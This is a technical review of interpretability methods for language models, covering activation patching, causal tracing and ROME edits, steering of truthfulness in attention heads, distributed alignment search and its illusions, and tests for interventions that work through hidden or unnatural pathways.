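In activation patching, researchers make the same choice when they pick a source prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This will not find a component that only represents that the answer should be a country, even if the model could not answer without it, because the component has the same value in both runs.

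The other difficulty is moving from numbers to concepts. Rerunning the prompt can show that the answer depended on the 128 numbers a certain head produced, but not that those numbers represent the landmark's identity. The claim that a model would have refused a request if it had recognised the request as harmful also requires a theory of which activations amount to recognising harm, and of what else in the model would have been different. Joshi and colleagues are right to ask for a structural model for claims like this. One of the open research questions they list is when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers. The two may coincide for statements about activations on one prompt with a stated replacement value, while statements about concepts need further argument.

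### Causal tracing and the success of edits

Hase and colleagues gave the first strong warning, from a real model, that an edit can succeed in the wrong place. Their experiment compares edits with causal tracing, the noise-and-restore method that Meng and colleagues used to decide where ROME should edit. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the subject reduces this to 0.001. Because facts differ in their starting probabilities, Hase and colleagues express the probability recovered as a fraction of what the noise removed:

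$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noised}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{noised}}}$$

An effect of 1 means that restoring the site brought the answer back completely. Several neighbouring layers are restored at once (five in the main experiments), so each layer's score partly reflects the effect of restoring its neighbours.

Causal tracing is a test of sufficiency, and its results are easy to overinterpret. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that an activation restored at a late layer carries the results of all the earlier layers, which processed the clean prompt. A large effect at layer 15 shows that information about the Space Needle is present there, but the weights of an earlier layer may have supplied it. The method is also sensitive to the amount of noise. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can sometimes answer correctly without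 any restoration.

Averaged over many facts, tracing effects are largest in early-to-middle MLPs, and ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default. But the effects vary a lot between facts, even though ROME's success at layer 6 seems to confirm that the facts are stored there. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J knows and found that for many of them the effects peaked in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If ROME works by overwriting a fact where the model stores it, editing layer 6 should work better for facts with large tracing effects there.

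To test this, they gave each edit a rewrite score, the increase in the probability of the new, false answer as a fraction of the largest possible increase:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{false}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}$$

At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, so edits did slightly worse where tracing indicated the fact was. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. In regressions on the rewrite scores, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8%.

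This comparison may be unfair to causal tracing, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation among facts to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other editing methods: MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. Besides inserting a false fact, they also tried erasing the true one, strengthening it, and making the model give the answer it gives under noise. In a fifth version, Fact Forcing, the input contains the same noise as in causal tracing, and the edit must make the model give the true answer anyway.

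Over all 20 combinations of method and goal, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left plenty for tracing effects to explain. Tracing effects never added more than 3.2 percentage points, and in most combinations they added much less. For instance, when one layer was fine-tuned to reproduce the noised answer, the choice of layer explained 6.7% of the variance and tracing effects added nothing.

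The largest gain came from Fact Forcing, the goal that most resembles causal tracing. Adding the tracing effects raised the explained variance from 63.4% to 66.6% when five layers were fine-tuned, and from 69.7% to 72.4% when one was. These gains are very unlikely to be due to chance, but a researcher choosing where to edit would still do better to ignore the tracing results and always pick the layer that works best on average. Looking only at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where one would most expect location to matter, did not help either, and tracing added 0.2 points for ROME.

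An edit at layer 6 can change a fact that seems to be stored at layer 18. Hase and colleagues suggest that this is because many layers could store a given fact, even though only some do. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a large enough addition at one layer may outweigh what the others contribute. This is only a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that it is a little surprising. Later layers depend on receiving the right inputs from earlier ones, and reordering a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it should matter where information enters.

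On this evidence, ROME's success at layer 6 is no reason to think a particular fact was stored there. The evidence does not show that causal tracing is wrong about where information travels. Hase and colleagues think that tracing and editing provide evidence on different questions. They also warn against generalizing too far from the result, since they studied short English statements of simple facts in two models, neither larger than GPT-J. They worked with whole layers, and a method that picked out individual neurons or directions might predict editing success better.

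### Truthfulness in randomly chosen heads

The facts in that experiment are narrow. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness, a much broader property, and compared a localised edit with the best edit they could find anywhere in the attention layers.

They began by reproducing an influential method called inference-time intervention, or ITI. They used Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's Llama-7B trained to follow instructions, which has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. The data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. For each head, they trained a probe to tell from the head's output whether the answer in the text was true or false, and kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They then added a steering vector to the output of each of these heads at every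 step as the model wrote its answer. The vector was the difference between the head's average output on true and on false answers, scaled by how much the head's output normally varies in that direction.

Two fine-tuned language models graded the answers, one for truthfulness and the other for informativeness. The main score was the product of the two, so that a model could not score well with truthful but uninformative answers.

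As a first control, Wang and Veitch drew 16 random sets of 16 heads, computed steering vectors for them in the same way as for the probed heads, and tried a range of strengths. The probed heads did much better, with a p-value of $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$. If the choice of heads made no difference, a gap this large would turn up about once in 60 million tries. Many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. By most standards of evidence, this would settle the question in favour of the probed heads.

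But the control was flawed because the probes and the steering vectors came from the same activations. If a head's output barely differs between true and false answers, its probe will be inaccurate and its steering vector will be mostly noise. The random heads may have failed because they received bad vectors, and a better vector might have worked just as well there. A fair comparison requires the best possible edit at each site.

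Wang and Veitch searched for it by training. They arranged the data in pairs, each with a question $x$, a true answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$, and used IPO, a method for training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It minimises

$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the probabilities of the original model and $\pi$ those of the edited one. The true answer has to gain on the false one by a set margin, $1/2\tau$. Because the target is a fixed margin, the training has no incentive to keep pushing the model further from its original behaviour.

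They also had to confine the edit to chosen heads. Let $o$ be the outputs of all the heads in a layer, placed end to end, and let $W$ be the matrix that converts them into an addition to the residual stream. Adding a rank-one matrix to $W$ changes the residual stream by $(u^{\top}o)\,b$, where $u$ and $b$ are vectors that the training adjusts. This change does not belong to any particular head. If we write $Wb$ in place of $b$, however, it splits into one term for each head:

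$$\Delta x = (u^{\top}o)\,Wb = (u^{\top}o)\sum_{h} W_h b_h$$

Here $W_h$ is the part of $W$ that handles head $h$, and $b_h$ acts as that head's steering vector. To restrict the edit to chosen heads, $b_h$ is set to zero for all the others. The factor $u^{\top}o$ sets the edit's strength, which can now vary between tokens.

As a benchmark, they trained an edit of this kind with no restriction on the heads. They describe this as fine-tuning the full model, though it changes only the output matrices of the attention layers, by one rank-one update each. This edit did far better than ITI, with an almost perfect balance of truthfulness and informativeness. When they restricted it to the 16 probed heads, out of 1,024, it did about as well. If they had stopped there, this would have looked like the best evidence for localisation that an edit could give.

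They then trained edits on the same random sets of heads as before. These edits often worked as well as those on the probed heads. The probed heads' large advantage had come from the way ITI computes its vectors.

Perhaps editing 16 heads gives the training enough freedom to produce any behaviour at any site. Wang and Veitch therefore sampled 24 heads at random and trained an edit on each separately. Five matched the benchmark, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the same proportion held for the whole model, about 200 heads could each make Alpaca truthful, although a sample of 24 leaves that number very uncertain. The other 19 heads did not reach the benchmark, so the site does make some difference, but not the difference that the probes measure.

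The restriction in the formula applies to $b$, which determines what the edit adds, but not to $u$, which determines how strongly it is applied. The strength of an edit at one head can therefore depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in its layer. If another head in the layer distinguishes true statements from false ones, the edit can use that information. So the experiment does not show that a random head contains what is needed for truthfulness. The conclusion about editing still holds, and is perhaps easier to understand, because a successful edit at one head may depend on information from several others.

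### Control and storage

Trained edits to the probed heads still scored slightly better than trained edits to random heads on a multiple-choice version of the test, which compares the probabilities that the model gives to fixed true and false answers. This advantage was much smaller than under ITI. Wang and Veitch suggest that the probed heads might have a special role in what the model "knows", as opposed to what it writes. The two can differ, since a model may give a true answer a higher probability than a false one but write something else because both probabilities are tiny. Wang and Veitch caution that the advantage is not rigorous evidence of localisation either.

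I think this leaves more room for localisation than Wang and Veitch allow when they call their case one "where localization clearly fails". Suppose we add a third component, C, to the toy model, so that the model answers "yes" when A + B + C is at least 1, and C is 0 on every ordinary prompt. Setting C to 1 produces "yes" just as reliably as setting A to 1, so being able to control the answer through A is no evidence either way about whether the model normally uses A. To find out, we would have to remove A and B on ordinary "yes" prompts and see whether the answer changes. Wang and Veitch added vectors to heads but did not remove any heads, so we don't know whether Alpaca needs the probed heads when it answers truthfully without the added vectors.

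The ICLR Blogposts version of *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* distinguishes a weak sense of localisation from a strong one. In the weak sense, a behaviour is localised at a site if some edit there can change it, so any successful edit trivially proves localisation. In the strong sense, the site must be unique or at least necessary, which we would need to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few attention heads. The paper finds no useful sense in between that would allow a random site to be just as good. That is right for someone who wants to control the model, but a model could store something in only one place even if edits in 200 other places could override it.

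Shih and colleagues tested both an edit and the route by which it took effect. They trained models to track a running state while reading a list of moves, then changed the state inside the model. The task had two versions, with different rules for combining moves. The model's next step followed from the altered state in 80% of cases in the first version and 91% in the second. They then removed possible connections between the altered state and the next step. In the first version, cutting a single attention link in layer 22 eliminated 94% of the edit's effect, cutting comparable links did not, and restoring the link brought the effect back. This is good evidence that the information travels by that link. In the second version, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, and a set of four links accounted for about 69%. The edits alone could not have shown that the route was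 more spread out in the second version, where they succeeded more often.

Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact, so there is no correct location to check a method against. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this in *LACUNA* by choosing the locations in advance. They continued training two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with personal details of invented people, such as phone numbers and driver's licences. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all of them.

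Boglioni and colleagues then tested unlearning methods, which try to remove specific information from a model. Current methods did well when judged by the model's answers, which is the usual measure. But they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks designed to recover the information often succeeded. When the researchers supplied the right location, even a simple method erased the information thoroughly and resisted the attacks better than the best existing methods.

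This may explain part of the earlier result on causal tracing. Hase and colleagues found that tracing did not help in erasing facts, but they judged erasure by the model's output, which can change while the information remains. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) similarly argues for editing the MLPs where a model looks up a fact rather than the later components that extract it for the answer, because an attacker might find another way to extract whatever is left. But in an ordinary model, nothing confines a fact to a fixed 5% of the weights, and some facts may have no compact location.

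## Can an intervention produce the right answer by a route the model does not normally use?

An edit can control a behaviour from a site that the unedited model does not need for that behaviour. It can also trigger a computation that never occurs on ordinary inputs and still produce the answer the researcher predicted. This is most likely when a program searches for the edit, because the search selects edits that produce the right answer, regardless of how the model reaches it.

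### Patching along one direction

The patching experiments described so far copy the complete output of a head or a layer. But when a feature lies along a direction that involves many neurons, copying any one of them copies a mixture. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. Their network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only when both are 1. It has two neurons:

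$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The network answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. If we guess that $h_1$ holds the first input, we expect that copying $h_1$ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) will change the answer to "true". The copy sets $h_1$ to 0.60 but leaves $h_2$ at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the answer is still "false". The network does hold the first input separately from the second, but along the direction $v = (0.94, 0.34)$. If we copy only the part of the activation that lies along $v$, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28, as in the run on (1, 1), and the answer is "true".

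In general, patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 means

$$\tilde{h} = h + (v^{\top}h_{\text{source}} - v^{\top}h)\,v$$

The component along $v$ takes its value from the source run, and everything at right angles to $v$ stays as it was.

In a real model nobody knows $v$ in advance. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it. The researcher writes a hypothesis as a small program with named variables. For each pair of prompts, the program gives the answer expected if one variable took its value from the other prompt. DAS then adjusts $v$ by gradient descent, with the model's weights frozen, so that patching along $v$ produces those answers as often as possible. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the patched model gives the predicted answer. DAS can also learn several directions at once, and a variant,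 Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns how many to use.

DAS can find real structure, but a perfect score does not always show what a site represents. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to compare two pairs of items and report whether both pairs match or both differ. DAS reached 100% accuracy, and further tests showed that the network stored whether each pair matched, separately from the items themselves. DAS also reached 100% on a task about whether one word implies another (as "dog" implies "mammal"), but there the site held the identities of the two words, not the relation between them.

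### A patch that works through an unused neuron

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that the route can be wrong too. Their example is a network with one input, $x$, and three neurons:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals $x$, and the signal travels through $h_3$. The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. The second is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is 0 on every input.

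Now we patch from a run on $x = 1$ into a run on $x = -1$, along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The component along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ in the source run and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ in the other, a difference of $\sqrt{2}$. Multiplying this by $v$ gives $(1, 1, 0)$, which we add to $(-1, 0, -1)$. The result is $(0, 1, -1)$, and the output is $2 \times 1 - 1 = 1$. The patch works as well as one along $h_3$, though it leaves $h_3$ untouched:

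| Patched direction | Neurons after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| $h_1$ alone | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| $h_2$ alone | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| $h_3$ alone | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ in equal parts | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
| the whole state | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone does not change the output. Patching along their sum does, because the patch uses the difference in $h_1$ between the two runs to change $h_2$, which affects the output. A researcher who saw only the outputs would conclude that the network represents $x$ along $v$.

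Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model's task is to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom reached the station, Tom handed a ticket to" with the name that appears only once, here "Anna". Earlier research had traced most of how the model does this. Heads in layers 7 and 8 record, at the last token, whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that record to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups and contributes almost nothing.

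DAS nevertheless found a direction in that MLP that seemed to encode the order of the names. For each patch, Makelov and colleagues measured the percentage reduction in the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name, which is the patch's intended effect.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
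|---|---|---|
| the whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| the learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| the learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The last row concerns the dimensions of the neuron activations that cannot affect the MLP's output. There are at least 2,304 of them, because the MLP's second matrix turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction that lies in those dimensions, most of the patch's effect disappeared, even though this part does nothing in the unpatched model. They tested the direction on names and sentence templates that DAS had not seen in training, so DAS had not simply fitted the direction to particular names.

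The learned direction in the residual stream behaves very differently, and Makelov and colleagues present it as a success for DAS. Removing the part that does not affect the three main name-copying heads makes little difference. The learned direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads are most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads in layers 7 and 8 also write to the learned direction. Everything the model has computed at the last token passes through the residual stream, so no earlier component can bypass a patch there. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend running DAS on the residual stream and confirming the results with other kinds of evidence.

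They also connect the illusion to ROME. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, an intervention along one direction in the MLP closely approximated a ROME edit. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. Such an edit can therefore work through a dormant direction whether or not the layer stores the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing showed no sign of them.

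### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They first object that the test for illusions rejects good directions. In the three-neuron network, $h_3$ plainly carries the signal. Its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, is the sum of $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which has no effect on the output, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When Wu and colleagues patch with the second vector alone, only 20% of the effect remains, so by this test $h_3$ is an illusion too.

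The 20% depends on whether $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ is rescaled. A patch along a direction uses a vector of length 1, and this one is shorter. After rescaling, it has the full effect and $h_3$ passes the test. But so does $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, because removing its disconnected part leaves a vector that points the same way. Without rescaling, this supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as $h_3$. The test therefore cannot pick out the bad direction in this network, with or without rescaling. It can distinguish more in GPT-2, where 768 dimensions of the MLP's activations affect its output, rather than one.

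Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The patch in the MLP made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as failing to find any structure. In their own study of Alpaca, DAS reached about 85%. A reduction in the logit difference can exaggerate a patch's importance. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, but the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that models often combine several components. One component that removes half the difference would not change the answer, but three such components together would.

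Their experiments on facts are easier to criticise, because they trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to reproduce one known answer, and would probably fail on any other pair. Makelov, Lange and colleagues partly agree in the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024), where they write that the effect appears strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, one of the developers of DAS, is a co-author of that version.

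The deepest disagreement is about what counts as a mechanism. The three-neuron toy network computes $x$, but it can also be described as computing $x - x + x$, with two contributions that cancel. Under that description, patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes one real contribution and leaves the others alone. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases like this as "latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Makelov and colleagues accept that there is no reason to prefer either description of the toy network, since rotating its hidden layer swaps the roles of the directions.

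They give two arguments against the possibility that the MLP in GPT-2 contains hidden signals that cancel. First, they still found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, and its effect was even stronger. The MLP can hardly have learned such a direction. Second, they expect similar directions in every MLP that lies between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs contained real signals that happened to cancel.

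Part of the dispute comes from not stating the claim precisely. The patch proves that a researcher can control the output along $v$, whatever the route. But for the claim that the unedited model uses $v$, it matters a great deal that $h_2$ is 0 on every ordinary input. Wu and colleagues are right that finding such a direction is a discovery about the network, though only about what the network could do under intervention.

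### Activations that no input produces

The patches through $h_2$ and $h_3$ both create unnatural states, so that alone does not explain the problem with the patch through $h_2$. The patch through $h_3$ produces $(-1, 0, 1)$, which no input can create because $h_1$ and $h_3$ are always equal.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that interventions commonly produce activations outside the range the model normally produces. Suppose a model's activations are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius $r$ around zero. Two of them, $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$, lie on the edge. If we patch the second number of $(0, r)$ into $(r, 0)$, we get $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle at a distance of $1.41\,r$ from the centre. They prove that the same happens for almost any shape other than a box aligned with the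 axes, given enough patches. They also measured such departures in language models for three common techniques: adding the average difference between two classes, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder (a network that describes activations as combinations of a few features), and Boundless DAS.

A departure is harmless to many claims if it does not affect later computation. If $W$ is the next matrix and $Wu = 0$, adding $u$ to the activation changes nothing that follows. The patch through $h_3$ is such a case, because its only unnatural feature is the value of $h_1$. A departure can also be harmless when the later layers depend only on the sign of a component and the patch leaves that sign unchanged.

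Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but now influences the answer. In their example, a small network recognises class A when the sum of three units is above zero. The researcher steers two class-B inputs towards class A, using the difference between the class averages as the steering vector.

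| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first input from A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| second input from A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| either input from B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first input from B, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| second input from B, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now classifies both steered inputs as class A, so the classification alone does not distinguish the two cases. In the first case, the network relies entirely on unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. In the second, it uses unit 1, as it does for a real member of the class.

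Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure from the model's normal internal states is harmful depends on the claim. A departure that later layers ignore is harmless to a claim about the model's output, but it could undermine a claim about what happens between input and output. Some departures also have no effect on the prompts tested but change the answer on others, and nobody can test every context.

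As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to the training of DAS that pulls each patched activation towards natural activations with the intended values. In Boundless DAS, a small penalty reduced the departures from natural activations without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, the penalty also helped the learned directions work on classes that DAS had not seen in training. But it reduces all departures, harmful or not, and the researchers had no general way to tell which were harmful.

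### Planting hidden pathways

To find out whether a test can detect false successes, researchers need cases where they know the answer. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such cases by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway unit computes

$$a = \max(0,\; u^{\top}\tilde{x} - b)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the input to a later MLP, $u$ is a chosen direction, and $b$ is slightly larger than the highest value of $u^{\top}\tilde{x}$ on any of the test prompts. The unit is therefore exactly 0 on all these prompts, and the model's answers do not change. An intervention that pushes the later layer beyond its usual range can switch the unit on. By switching the pathways off again, Liu and Chen could see whether a successful intervention had depended on them. They counted it as a false success if the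 answer then changed back.

The models had to choose "he" or "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that" in one task, and "is" or "are" after openings such as "The keys near the cabinet" in the other. In total, Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions on 928 configurations of the models.

In Liu and Chen's tests, the distance between a patched activation and natural ones did not reliably identify false successes. They evaluated each distance measure by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. The two measures most directly based on nearby natural activations had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 on the gender task, where false successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on either task. Other measures at the patched site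 sometimes did better but were inconsistent.

The three-neuron network shows how this is possible. Its natural states all have the form $(t, 0, t)$. The correct patch produces $(-1, 0, 1)$, which is 1.41 from the nearest natural state, while the patch through $h_2$ produces $(0, 1, -1)$, which is 1.22 away. Distance at the site gives the same weight to the harmless change in $h_1$ as to the change in $h_2$ that alters the output. Liu and Chen suggest another reason for their result, which is that a small, typical-looking change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger change.

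For their own test, they first record the activity range of each MLP neuron downstream of the intervention, using ordinary prompts that lead to a given answer. They then repeat the intervention while keeping each of these neurons within its range for the answer produced. If much of the preference for that answer disappears, the intervention depended on unnatural activity. The test worked well for three of the four kinds of pathway they planted, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 1.00. Those three involve either new units or existing neurons driven outside their usual range, which the test can detect.

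The fourth kind is harder to detect because it spreads its effect over 128 neurons and keeps each within its normal range, so only the combination is unnatural. The test scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on these pathways in the three larger models. A version that compares whole patterns of activity raised this to between 0.73 and 0.85 in many cases, but scored only 0.48 on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.57 in GPT-2. Liu and Chen regard this case as unsolved.

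Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models with hidden pathways already planted in them. For the three easily detected kinds, the planted pathways produced most of the effect in 81 to 100% of DAS's successes on the gender task. These pathways were easier for DAS to exploit than the model's own mechanism. On subject–verb agreement, the share varied much more, from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen attribute the low figures in GPT-2 to the strength of the model's natural signal for agreement.

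In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers during training largely corrected the problem. The success rate on the gender task fell from 94–98% to 87–89%, but fewer than 5% of the remaining successes depended mainly on the planted pathways. The penalty did not help enough when DAS could not use the directions that carried the genuine signal. DAS still sometimes succeeded, and at least 92% of those successes came mainly through planted pathways.

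### How common are hidden pathways in unmodified models?

The planted pathways show what DAS does when a shortcut exists, but not how often ordinary models contain one, so Liu and Chen also applied their test to the original models. Among successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% relied on neurons outside their natural range for more than a typical margin of preference. This figure covers copying whole activations, adding average differences and ordinary DAS. The same methods produced no such cases in Qwen2.5-7B, although few interventions on the gender task succeeded in that model.

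Liu and Chen then barred DAS from using the direction it had originally learned and one or more of the directions along which activations vary most. If the only genuine signal lies in those directions, any success must come by another route. With one direction of greatest variation excluded, DAS still succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, and none of these successes relied on neurons outside their range. This is probably because the genuine signal extends over more directions than the search excluded, as Wu and colleagues had argued.

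The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of restricted DAS's successes on subject–verb agreement did rely on such activity (49 of 154 with one direction of greatest variation excluded, and 47 of 155 with four). All of these cases came from interventions at the last token, where copying the whole activation produced none. The neurons involved are active on ordinary inputs, but the patch had pushed their activity too far. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the correct mechanism in an unmodified model. Later layers may also react to the test itself, which would exaggerate the dependence.

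The low figures are reassuring only about the kinds of false success the test can detect. When Liu and Chen applied the same criterion to their planted pathways, it caught 80 to 94% of false successes of the three easier kinds, but at most 2.6% of those that worked through unnatural combinations. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention. Ordinary patching therefore rarely seems to work by driving single neurons beyond their normal range on these simple grammatical tasks. That removes one serious worry about the method, but it could still work through unnatural combinations or through attention.

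### When a part has more effect than the whole

Another warning sign, visible without any knowledge of the later layers, is that copying one direction has more effect than copying the entire activation that contains it. In GPT-2's MLP, copying the learned direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while copying the entire activation made it slightly larger. Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues validated in the residual stream had more effect than the entire activation, 140.7% against 123.6%. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain how this happens.

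Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source activation and the original one, and let $w$ be the gradient, which gives the change in the output per unit of change in each part of the activation. To first order, meaning that we treat $w$ as constant during the patch, copying the whole activation changes the output by $w^{\top}\Delta$. Patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes it by

$$e(d) = (w^{\top}d)(d^{\top}\Delta)$$

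For example, take $w = (1, 1)$ and $\Delta = (3, -1)$. Patching both numbers has an effect of $3 - 1 = 2$, while patching only the first has an effect of 3 and patching only the second has an effect of −1. In this approximation, the effects of parts at right angles to each other always add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. The first number's larger effect comes from leaving out the −1 and does not show that it represents the concept better.

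A search for the largest effect would go further still. For a single pair of inputs, the maximum is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(w^{\top}\Delta + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\right)$$

and the direction that reaches it lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. In the example this gives about 3.24. The halfway direction combines a part along which the inputs differ with a part to which the output responds, and these need not be the same. If $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1)$, the input changes only the first number and the output depends only on the second. Copying everything then has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This is the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described.

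DAS normally learns by minimising cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the intended answer becomes more probable. This loss therefore favours a larger effect even after the patch has matched what the source input would have done. To test whether this causes DAS to overshoot, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the loss and kept the same starting directions. They used fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters and patched the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. With cross-entropy, the median effect of DAS was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of replacing the input, depending on the model. With a loss that targeted the effect of replacing the input, DAS came within a median of 3% of it.

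Inside the network, patching a direction learned by DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 combinations of word and layer tested in six small models. At 4,300 combinations, the DAS patch had some effect and the whole-state patch had no significant positive effect, though most of these DAS effects were small. Keeping the later attention patterns as they were in the unpatched run removed 58% of the DAS patch's total excess effect over the whole-state patch. The learned direction can make the model attend more to the patched word, which the whole state often does not do. Liu and Chen's test would not detect this kind of route.

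Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check in three steps:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same site. Because some sites matter only in combination, also measure what the site adds when one other part of the sentence is patched at the same layer, and use the larger value.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training of the direction, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
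3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B completes the film review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The patches come from a negative review. An effect of 1 means that the patch changes the model's preference between "great" and "terrible" as much as replacing the whole review would.

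| Patched state | Learned direction | Whole state | Learned direction, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 0.01 |
| last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

Judging by the learned effects alone, "cherished" at layer 10 looks far more important than "sweet" at layer 2, but the whole-state patches have a larger effect at "sweet". Most of the learned effect at "cherished" comes from changes in attention, and without those changes the two kinds of patch have nearly the same effect. In the last row, the model computes its answer directly from the patched state, so attention plays no part in the excess there.

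The reference includes at most one other part of the sentence, so it can underestimate a site that works only together with several others. A ratio below 1 is not evidence against a direction, because the reference may count what the site contributes in combination with another part of the sentence, while the learned patch changes only the site.

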